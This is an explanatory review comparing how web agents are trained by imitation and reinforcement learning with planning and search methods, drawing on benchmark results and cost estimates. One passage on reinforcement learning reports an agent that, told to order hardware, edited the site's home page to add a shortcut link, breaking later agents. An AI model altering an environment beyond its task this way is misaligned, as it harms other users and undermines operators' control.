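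More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. With a limit of 30 steps, a model trained on 1% of an earlier version of the data scored 44.5% on WebVoyager, one trained on 10% scored 63.2%, and one trained on all of it scored 68.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, going from 10% to all of the data added only 1.5 points.

MolmoWeb also has trouble recovering from mistakes and sometimes gets stuck clicking or scrolling in the same place. After a click that does nothing, the page looks the same, so the most probable action is often the same click again. MolmoWeb scored 61.4% on WebVoyager when it always took its most probable action and 68.5% when it chose with some randomness.

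Letting the agent start over helped more than giving it more steps. At least one of three 30-step attempts succeeded on 86.2% of the WebVoyager tasks, compared with 78.2% for a single 100-step attempt. Some of the difference comes from giving the judge three chances to make a mistake, but the result fits the idea that an agent rarely recovers once it has gone wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, and Ai2 used it for MolmoWeb 2.

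### People, programs and models as demonstrators

Human demonstrations seem the obvious way to teach an agent to use websites made for people. Ai2 collected 36,000 of them with a browser extension that recorded each click and screenshot. Workers ticked off each part of a task as they finished it, and another person reviewed the recording.

Gupta and colleagues found that demonstrations from people were worse training data than demonstrations from a model. They collected 2,700 of each for the same instructions. The agent trained on the human demonstrations scored 35.4% on WebVoyager and 9.0% on Online-Mind2Web, while the agent trained on the model's demonstrations scored 53.0% and 16.8%.

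The researchers suggest that people explore more on unfamiliar sites, so their recordings contain detours that are hard to imitate. The model could read the page's underlying structure and took a more direct route. The written reasoning may also matter, because a model records its reasoning as it works, while the reasoning in the human demonstrations had to be added afterwards and may not match why the person clicked.

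A simple program can also produce demonstrations. To make 16,000 of MolmoWeb's demonstrations, software mapped the links on 500 popular websites and then followed a chosen path through them. A language model then wrote an instruction to match the page where the path ended. These demonstrations are easy to produce, and the final address shows whether the program reached the intended page, but they cover only navigation.

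The remaining source of demonstrations is the model's own successful attempts, as in WebGym. These contain pages the model itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake and recovers from, so they reduce the mismatch behind Ross and Bagnell's bound. But collecting them requires live browsing and a judge, and it yields no demonstrations of tasks the model never completes.

### Training only on the right steps

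A successful demonstration can still contain many bad steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate those too, just as GRPO reinforces the wasted clicks in a successful rollout.

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by grading each step. The researchers ran OpenAI's computer-use model 16 times on each of 1,326 tasks on live websites and kept 13,338 successful trajectories. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then proposed three alternatives to each action and scored the action from 0 to 10. Fewer than half of the steps in these trajectories scored above 5.

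The researchers kept the other steps in the history that the model reads but excluded them from the loss. If the demonstrator clicks the wrong link and then goes back, the model learns to go back from that page without learning to click the link.

In the first comparison, this reduced the training data from 97,000 steps to 46,000 and raised the WebVoyager score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 29.9% to 39.6%. With the full data and four test runs, the score rose from 32.6% to 43.4%, far more than chance would explain. The gain on Online-Mind2Web, from 12.3% to 17.0%, is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

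The claim that most steps were wrong needs some caution because the grader is strict. It lowers the score of even a harmless action if a better one was available. When people graded 100 randomly chosen steps, they agreed with o4-mini on 73 and approved slightly more steps than it did. The filter probably works partly by removing harmless detours, which may also be why model demonstrations beat human ones in the MolmoWeb test.

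The computer-use model doesn't reveal its reasoning, so He and colleagues had o4-mini write reasoning for each step afterwards. Adding it made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single WebVoyager attempt, but the share of tasks the model completed at least once in four attempts rose from 57.2% to 64.2%. The added reasoning seems to have made the model's attempts more varied, which would help if reinforcement learning came next.

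These scores can't be compared with Fara-7B's because the two sets of tests used different tasks, software and website access. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was in both, scored 30.0% on WebVoyager in the WebSTAR tests and 66.4% in the Fara-7B tests.

### Recordings go out of date

Agents can learn by imitation without visiting live websites during training, but changes to those websites can still make tasks unusable. He et al. had to drop 785 of 2,111 tasks from earlier collections (37%) before recording anything, because some websites now asked for human verification or denied access, and others had errors or new addresses.

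Recordings also go out of date when a website changes. A model trained on them learns outdated clicks, but its loss keeps falling, so the problem doesn't show up during training. In reinforcement learning on the live site, those clicks would stop earning rewards.

Developers can record new demonstrations when website changes make old ones outdated. At $1 each, replacing a tenth of Fara-7B's demonstrations would cost about $15,000. Agents that read the page as they go should cope with small changes, and most demonstrations teach habits that apply to many websites. Website changes most affect demonstrations that teach exact routes through particular sites.

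### How much imitation before reinforcement learning?

Most recent projects combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so they have to decide when to switch from one to the other. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of this decision for web agents.

The teacher model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, produced the demonstrations, and the student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, learned to imitate them. The researchers saved copies of the student at regular intervals, then continued training from each copy with GRPO. They counted the computation for both stages, including the teacher's failed attempts.

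The best time to switch also depends on other settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers ran 1,370 randomly chosen configurations. They drew random samples from these runs 1,000 times and counted how often each setting appeared in the sample's best run. This distinguishes settings that consistently give the best results from those that did so once by luck, but it can't reveal good combinations that were never tried.

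The experiments used two controlled environments where programs check the result. MiniWoB++ has small single-page tasks that take two to five steps, and WorkArena has office tasks in business software that take three to ten steps. In the table, "known" tasks are new variations of tasks from training.

| Success rate | MiniWoB++, known | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, known | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
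| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning did best everywhere, although its lead on new WorkArena tasks is within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing on WorkArena because the untrained student rarely succeeded. Even the combined method never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the teacher and the scarcity of rewards.

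The best time to switch from imitation to reinforcement learning was early, but not immediately. On MiniWoB++, a run that switched early matched the best result of pure imitation with about 55% of the computation, using roughly 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations across both stages instead of 11 × 10^18. Vattikonda and colleagues don't recommend a fixed ratio. In their WorkArena comparison, they switched after 4 of 20 training epochs.

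One possible reason to switch early is that imitation reduces the variety in the model's choices, which GRPO depends on. That variety fell sharply at the start of supervised fine-tuning and slowly after that.

The reinforcement learning stage also caused problems that demonstrations would have avoided. An agent that was supposed to order hardware through a catalogue instead edited its home page to add a direct link to the order form. The change persisted, and other agents that later found the altered page failed for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour.

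On live websites, the best split between imitation and reinforcement learning may include more imitation than the study found. The study counts arithmetic operations but leaves out the time spent waiting for pages and the cost of a judge. An attempt by the small student takes far less computation than one by the teacher but about as much browser time, so the student's advantage shrinks once browser time is counted. Live tasks are also longer, so an untrained model succeeds less often.

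### Why did more demonstrations lead to a worse agent?

OpenWebRL provides the only comparison, on live websites, of reinforcement learning with and without prior imitation training. Imitation training helped most on hard tasks. On the hard part of Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 22.3 points after imitation, but by only 2.3 points when it started from the original model.

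More imitation didn't help. Yang and colleagues compared their standard warm start of three passes over 412 demonstrations with one of three passes over 1,900. The model trained on 1,900 started out relatively strong, but it soon stopped improving and finished below the model trained on 412.

They suggest that heavy imitation may reduce the model's *plasticity*, its ability to change in later training, or give it habits that are hard to refine by trial and error. This explanation fits the loss of variety that Vattikonda and colleagues measured and their finding that switching early works best.

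But the two sets also differ in how the demonstrations were chosen. For the 412, Yang and colleagues took the shortest successful attempt at each task, mostly on popular websites, and limited the number of tasks per site. The 1,900 covered a wider range of tasks and were less selected. Training on the 1,900 also meant processing about 4.6 times as many demonstrations in total, counting repeats. The worse result could come from the amount of imitation, the choice of demonstrations, or both.

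The choice of demonstrations is a plausible cause, since in WebSTAR half the data worked better once the bad steps were removed. But that difference appeared straight after imitation, while the problem in OpenWebRL appeared only during reinforcement learning. That timing is easier to explain by a loss of plasticity or variety.

Research on mathematical reasoning suggests that a lot of imitation is not harmful in itself. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models that imitated until they stopped improving gained less from reinforcement learning but finished with higher scores than models that switched early. They reached 57.0 on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 51.0 for the early switchers. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that after a strong start from imitation,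 reinforcement learning could be cut to a tenth of its usual length and keep most of the gain. MolmoWeb 2 also improved by about 10 points on Online-Mind2Web after two rounds of imitation.

Plasticity is therefore a reasonable guess, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Two more runs would help separate the explanations. One would start from 412 demonstrations picked at random from the larger set, and the other from 1,900 chosen as carefully as the original 412. If the random 412 did as badly as the full 1,900, the choice of demonstrations would explain the poor result. If the careful 1,900 also stopped improving early, the amount of imitation would be the likelier cause.

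## What can structured reasoning do without further training, and when is it the better choice?

Either of those two runs would take hundreds of GPU hours. Structured reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can revise the procedure around the model and test the new version the same day.

The argument for structured reasoning is that training on live websites is expensive and the rewards are noisy. Strong general models have already learned what a filter or a checkout page does. When they fail, it is often because they planned badly, lost track of a requirement or stopped too early, and a better procedure should fix these errors at lower cost than further training.

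Live training is difficult, although a single run for a small model costs only a few thousand dollars. The claims about what models know and why they fail are less well supported.

### What general models know about websites

Instructions should help a model little with software it already knows how to use. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues gave agents a tutorial for each task. The tutorials raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 44.9% to 51.7% on everyday desktop software and from 14.8% to 36.1% on specialised scientific software. The model knew common programs fairly well and unusual ones badly, and the same is probably true of websites.

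*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test. A model receives a page and an action, and describes the page that will follow. A judge then uses the description to pick which of two real pages came from that action. With GPT-4o's descriptions, the judge was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. With descriptions from an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for this purpose, the judge was right 80.8% of the time.

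The small model scored 62.9% even before that training, so GPT-4o's low score probably reflects vague wording as much as a lack of knowledge. Still, general knowledge of price filters doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what this shop's filter will do.

### Why agents fail

Many failures on live websites don't come from the agent's reasoning, so better reasoning can't fix them. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed live attempts and traced only 27 to the model's reasoning or knowledge. Han sorted 100 live tasks by the best result the agent achieved in any run. The agent answered about 55 correctly, and most of the others had outdated reference answers or unreachable sites. Han attributed only 3 to a wrong decision or a path the agent never found. This count leaves out mistakes that the agent made in one run and avoided in another, so the share of tasks with such mistakes in a single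 run is presumably higher.

Agents fail for different reasons on self-hosted sites, because these sites don't block them. *WebNavigator* (2026) gives an agent a stored map of each site. On WebArena, 58.7% of the agent's failures came after it had reached the right page, when it gave a wrong answer, missed a requirement or misjudged whether it had finished. Only 12.4% came from picking the wrong page or none.

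Agents without such a map have more trouble reaching the pages they need, especially on long tasks. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine information from several pages, 90 of 100 failed attempts missed at least one required page. In 40, the agent stopped before checking everything. Some attempts had both problems.

Missing memories seem to matter less than poor navigation. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tests agents on tasks that depend on a user's browsing history. In 62% to 96% of failures, depending on the model, the agent had received the right memory but couldn't navigate to the target.

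Web agents fail more because they can't turn a sensible step into the right clicks than because they plan badly, according to Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*. They compared models' plans for 104 live tasks with plans based on experts' annotations, and also gave agents the expert plans to test how well they carried them out. GPT-5 nano's plans left out only 4.2% of the experts' steps. All three models in the study were small and cheap, so a stronger model might click more accurately.

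The case for structured reasoning is therefore strongest for checking an agent's work. Agents often reach the right page and then overlook a requirement or stop too soon. A procedure that makes them look again could catch these mistakes, but it can do little about a CAPTCHA.

### Planning the sofa task

The simplest procedure for the sofa task is the reason-then-act loop, or ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then an action. It might note that the results include sofas of every colour and then click the filter for black. This takes one model call per action. But the agent never compares the click with an alternative, and it has to notice by itself if the filter does nothing.

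The performance of even this simple loop depends heavily on the harness. Using this loop, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of the WebArena-Lite tasks in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, but 47.7% of a similar selection in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025). That gap is larger than the gains researchers report for elaborate search or look-ahead, so only comparisons between versions of an agent within one study are useful.

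Simple changes to the harness can also improve results. Dihan and colleagues' harness offered the model only the types of action possible on the current page and rejected proposed actions that would fail, such as clicking a disabled button. Success rose from 47.7% to 53.5%, while the average number of proposed actions fell from 9.3 to 8.7. The gain is nine tasks out of 155 and may be partly luck, but the changes require almost no extra resources.

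A planning agent first splits the task into subgoals, such as finding the sofas, applying the filters, sorting by price, checking the seats and rating, and filling the cart. Models tend to write too many subgoals. In tests by Aghzal and colleagues, GPT-5 nano's plans averaged 5.5 subgoals and took 11.9 actions, compared with 3.0 and 7.1 for the expert plans. Having the model write its plans in PDDL, a formal planning language that states each step's preconditions and effects, reduced the averages to 4.4 subgoals and 8.9 actions.

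In either format, the agent writes the plan before it has seen much of the site, so the plan may rely on a leather filter that the shop doesn't have. Aghzal and colleagues had a model check whether each subgoal had succeeded. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could revise the rest of the plan or start a new one. One round of revision substantially improved task success. The checks add model calls for each subgoal, but they target one of the more common faults.

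*WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies how far ahead the agent plans. Before each planning step, a model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how unfamiliar the page is and how difficult the remaining work looks. At 0.4 or below, the agent writes a full plan and begins with its first subgoal. Above 0.4, it chooses only the next subgoal. On the sofa task, the agent might plan every step on a familiar shop's site, then switch to planning one subgoal at a time after a filter fails.

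The WebUncertainty agent also rates its confidence in each candidate action, and these ratings steer a search through the possible actions. Let E be the average confidence, and let H measure how evenly the confidence is spread, where 1 means that all candidates have the same rating. Then

lack of knowledge = 1 − E

ambiguity = H × E

Ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.20 for lack of knowledge and 0.80 for ambiguity, which suggests several good options. If one fails, the agent tries another from the same page. Ratings of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.80 for lack of knowledge and 0.18 for ambiguity, which suggests the agent is guessing. After a failure, it goes back and explores elsewhere. But the formula doesn't always make sense, since ratings of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.63 for lack of knowledge even though the agent has one clear favourite.

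On 129 live WebVoyager tasks, Qwen-Max succeeded 46.5% of the time with the original WebVoyager agent and 63.6% with WebUncertainty, but the average time rose from 205 to 351 seconds. Removing only the confidence ratings lowered WebUncertainty's success rate by 9.3 points. AgentOccam, a simpler agent without this kind of search, reached 58.9% in 307 seconds with the same model. With so few tasks, the 4.7-point gap between AgentOccam and WebUncertainty could be chance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also left out unstable pages and open-ended questions, which removed some of the main difficulties of live websites.

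### Trying several routes

Tree search lets an agent return to an earlier page and try something else. Each page it visits becomes a node in a tree, with a branch for each action it might take there. The sofa results page might have branches for the colour filter, the price sort and a more specific search. A judge scores the pages reached so far, and the agent continues from the most promising one.

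*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs a search like this for each subtask. In the paper's example, to find the best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022, the agent looks for the sales report, sets the dates and then adds up the sales by brand. If a subtask assumes something that doesn't exist, such as a sales report on a shop's front page, the agent rewrites the subtask. The software records what the agent has tried on each page so that one branch doesn't repeat another's mistakes. The model also evaluates unexplored pages in the background and follows plain links in advance.

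GPT-4o completed 23.9% of the WebArena tasks with the search switched off, taking 8.2 minutes per task. With five branches per page and a depth of five, it completed 35.8% and took 12.4 minutes per task. Most of the gain didn't require a deep tree, since five branches at a depth of one gave 31.5%. An older tree search with the same model completed 19.2% and took 20.8 minutes per task.

### When there is no way back

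These results come from self-hosted sites, where the software can reset the site and repeat the actions that led to an earlier page. Going back is even easier in programming, where *TreeFlex* (2026) restores a saved copy of the code. An agent cannot reset a live site, so Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left tree search out of their live tests in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*

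Reloading an earlier address often doesn't fully restore the page. For example, the address of the sofa results may not include the chosen filters or the text in a half-completed form. The Branch-and-Browse agent therefore loads the nearest saved address and replays only the actions that came after it. But if the shop has reordered its products in the meantime, the replayed click can open a different sofa.

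Dihan and colleagues guard against this by replaying the route in a second browser tab. Before each action, their WebOperator agent compares the page with a stored version from the first visit. If the two don't match, the agent abandons the replay and leaves the original tab unchanged. On a page that changes with every visit, the comparison may always fail, which would reduce the search to a single path again.

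Actions with lasting effects cause a deeper problem, because they can make earlier pages in the tree out of date. If the agent puts a sofa in the cart, for example, those pages still show the shop with an empty cart. WebOperator treats clicks on most buttons as risky and postpones them. After a risky click, it checks which type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request usually changes something on the server. If the click changed something, the agent discards the earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.

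Only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance as having lasting effects actually had them, so it postpones many harmless actions. Its more accurate check runs only after the click, when an order, for example, may already have been placed.

Without such precautions, search can lower an agent's score. In tests by Dihan and colleagues, an agent that proposed several actions at each step but didn't search scored 54.8%. Adding a basic tree search lowered this to 51.6%, while the complete system reached 60.0%. The single-path agent with checks on its actions scored 53.5%, so everything added after that, including the search, brought 6.5 points and required 3.6 times as many proposed actions.

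### Looking ahead instead of going back

An agent doesn't need to go back if it can predict the result of an action before taking it. WebDreamer, a system by Gu and colleagues, uses GPT-4o as a world model to make these predictions. On the sofa task, the agent might consider clicking the colour filter, sorting by price or opening the first product. For each action, the model briefly describes how the page would change. It then scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and averages several such scores. On the live site, the agent carries out only the action with the highest average.

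Look-ahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on 104 from Mind2Web-Live. With so few tasks, either gain could be chance, though the success rate rose on both benchmarks. On self-hosted shopping tasks, the agent took 179 seconds per task with look-ahead, 88 without it and 786 with tree search.

Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well. The model generated actions that wouldn't have been available on the predicted page, and every route began to look plausible.

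An agent that compares the predicted outcomes of several actions might do better simply because it considers more than one action. On WebArena-Lite, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* measures this effect separately from the effect of the predictions. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of the tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and chose one, and 28.5% when it also read a predicted outcome for each. Choosing among five actions therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain. The predictions require five more model calls per step. They also come from the specially trained 8-billion-parameter model, so only the model that chooses the actions needs no further training.

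### Instructions can replace predictions

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much predictions add when the agent already has instructions. Their agent proposes three actions, and a judge, which is the same model with a different prompt, chooses one. In some versions, the judge also receives predicted outcomes. In the most favorable version, it receives the real outcomes, which the researchers obtained by saving the state of a virtual machine, trying each action, taking a screenshot and restoring the saved state.

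The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The ranges cover different prediction methods and different numbers of steps predicted ahead.

| | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Three proposals and a judge | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Judge also reads predicted outcomes | 47.0–49.4% | 51.5–54.0% |
| Judge also sees real outcomes | 46.8–50.6% | 57.5–58.0% |

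When the agent had a tutorial, written predictions lowered its success rate, and even perfect knowledge of the next screens added at most 0.6 points, far less than the variation between runs. Better world models would therefore not have helped much in that setting. Without a tutorial, seeing the real outcomes two steps ahead added about 3 points.

To find out why the real outcomes helped so little, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. Most often, the agent had misjudged whether the task was complete. The second most common cause was the judge's failure to recognise which action would make progress, and it often chose one that had already failed. A model's sorting is only approximate, but agents make the same checking mistakes on self-hosted websites.

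The study covers desktop software and one family of models, so the result may not fully apply to live websites. The tutorials were also unusually good. People had found and tested 31% of those for the everyday software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web and looking at the opening screen. On the 110 tasks that had both kinds of tutorial, the agent did equally well with either. When a stronger model writes instructions for a weaker one, some of the gain comes from the stronger model's knowledge. The stronger model may have much less information about a small furniture shop that nobody has written about.

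An agent can also store what it learns from its own attempts. *WebXSkill* (2026) saves *skills*, which are short sequences of actions the agent can rerun, such as searching a shop and sorting the results. The skills ran without errors 96% of the time on a shopping site but only 52% on a complicated administration site, although many of the errors there were harmless. The agent also has to use its skills well. It used none in 36% of its failures, and in another 38% the skill worked but the agent went wrong afterwards. A site redesign can break a stored skill, but replacing it is much cheaper than retraining a model.

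### More calls can make an agent worse

The simplest way to use more computation is to sample several actions from the model at each step and take the most common one. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the open model gpt-oss-120b on the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web. It also tests an *arbiter*, an extra model call that chooses among the proposed actions. The last column below shows the tokens per task divided by the success rate.

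| At each step | Success rate | Tokens per task | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 22.6% | 169,000 | 0.7 million |
| Vote among 5 proposals | 20.2% | 888,000 | 4.4 million |
| Vote among 20 proposals | 15.1% | 3.6 million | 24 million |
| 5 proposals, one arbiter | 27.4% | 960,000 | 3.5 million |
| 5 proposals, vote among 10 arbiters | 30.7% | 2.1 million | 6.8 million |

More votes made the agent worse, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote. If three proposals open the right sofa in three different ways and two click the same advertisement, the advertisement wins. An arbiter can group the three together, but it sometimes overrules a correct choice that nearly all the proposals agreed on.

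The researchers therefore call the arbiter only when the proposals disagree strongly. If nine of ten proposals are to open the same product, the agent opens it, but if they split four, three and three, the arbiter decides. This did better than voting on every step and used fewer tokens. Failed attempts also had more disagreement than successful ones, so a split vote is a useful warning that the attempt may fail.

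Longer reasoning has similarly mixed effects. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites tests in which more reasoning effort gave agents equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

### Somebody has already paid for the training

Structured reasoning usually still relies on reinforcement learning, because most developers of strong general models train them with it, as OpenAI did for Operator. A user who adds a planner to such a model saves on training because the developer has already paid for it. Structured reasoning is therefore an alternative to training one's own agent, but its success doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary.

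The gains may also shrink as models improve. When Nguyen and colleagues tested models on everyday software, a tutorial added 11.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for Qwen3-VL-32B and only 2.5 for the newer and stronger Qwen3.8-27B. On the scientific software, it still added 15.2 points for the newest model. Instructions apparently remain useful for programs a model doesn't know well, and become less useful as it learns the common ones. Most of the results for search and look-ahead come from GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and early 2025, so the same methods may add less to a current model.

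Training has also produced larger gains on the same benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. The reinforcement learning stage of Yang and colleagues added 20 points, compared with 11 for look-ahead and 8 for the ten arbiters. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and starting scores all differed.

### How many tasks before training pays off?

The user of a structured agent pays for its extra calls on every task, while a trainer pays mainly once. Training becomes cheaper overall after N completed tasks, where

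N = training cost / difference in cost per completed task

As an illustration, suppose a small model costs $3,000 to train and $0.05 per attempt, and succeeds 67% of the time. A general model with structured reasoning costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time. Each completed task then costs 0.05 / 0.67 = $0.075 with the trained model and 0.40 / 0.70 = $0.571 with the general one. The trained model saves about $0.50 per completed task, so it recovers its training cost after about 6,000 tasks (N). That would take more than eleven years for someone who delegates ten tasks a week, and about a week for a company that handles a thousand a day.

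The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Completed tasks to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 6,000 |
| Training takes ten runs and costs $30,000 | 60,000 |
| The general model costs $0.10 per attempt | 44,000 |
| Each failed attempt also costs the user $1 | 6,900 |
| Each failure costs $1, and the trained model succeeds only 28% of the time | never |

The last row matters because OpenWebRL's developers scored one of their models at 67% on Online-Mind2Web, while Ai2 scored the same model at 28%. If failures cost nothing, the lower score raises the break-even point only to about 7,600 tasks, because each attempt is cheap. But if someone has to notice and repair each failure, the repairs make a cheap agent that usually fails more expensive overall than one that costs more per attempt but usually succeeds.

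The calculation also leaves out maintenance. If website changes force retraining every six months, the agent has to complete another 6,000 tasks in each period. A structured agent needs maintenance too, and somebody has to build its planner and search, but a developer can move it to a cheaper or better model without starting again. At these prices, structured reasoning is clearly the better choice for a few hundred varied tasks, while training is cheaper for one kind of task repeated many thousands of times, provided the trained agent's success rate holds up.

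### What people can inspect

A structured agent gives people more to examine because its log can contain its plan, the actions it rejected, the outcomes it predicted and the score of each. If the agent puts a sofa with the wrong number of seats in the cart, a developer can check whether the plan omitted that requirement, the judge scored the wrong page highly or the harness clicked in the wrong place. The developer can then add a rule that the agent must check every requirement before it adds anything to the cart.

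A trained agent leaves a log of its actions and written reasoning too. But if it has learned to trust filters without checking them, that habit is spread across billions of weights, so the developer can't find it and correct it directly. The usual remedy is more training, followed by tests to check that nothing else got worse.

Developers can also test the parts of a structured agent separately. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the agent's predicted outcomes with real ones, ran it again and learned that better predictions would hardly help. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had to train another model without one ingredient of their training to find out whether it mattered.

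However, a readable explanation may not be the real reason for an action, because nothing guarantees that the plan and reasons a model writes determine what it does next. Han's agent acknowledged in its reasoning that its actions had changed nothing, and then repeated them. The confidence ratings in WebUncertainty are also numbers that the model writes, and a rating of 0.9 doesn't mean the action works nine times out of ten.

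A developer can test an explanation by changing it. If the agent's stated reason for choosing the price sort is that it predicts a list of cheap sofas, the developer can swap that prediction with the one for the colour filter and run the step again. If the agent still chooses the price sort, the prediction probably had little effect on the choice.
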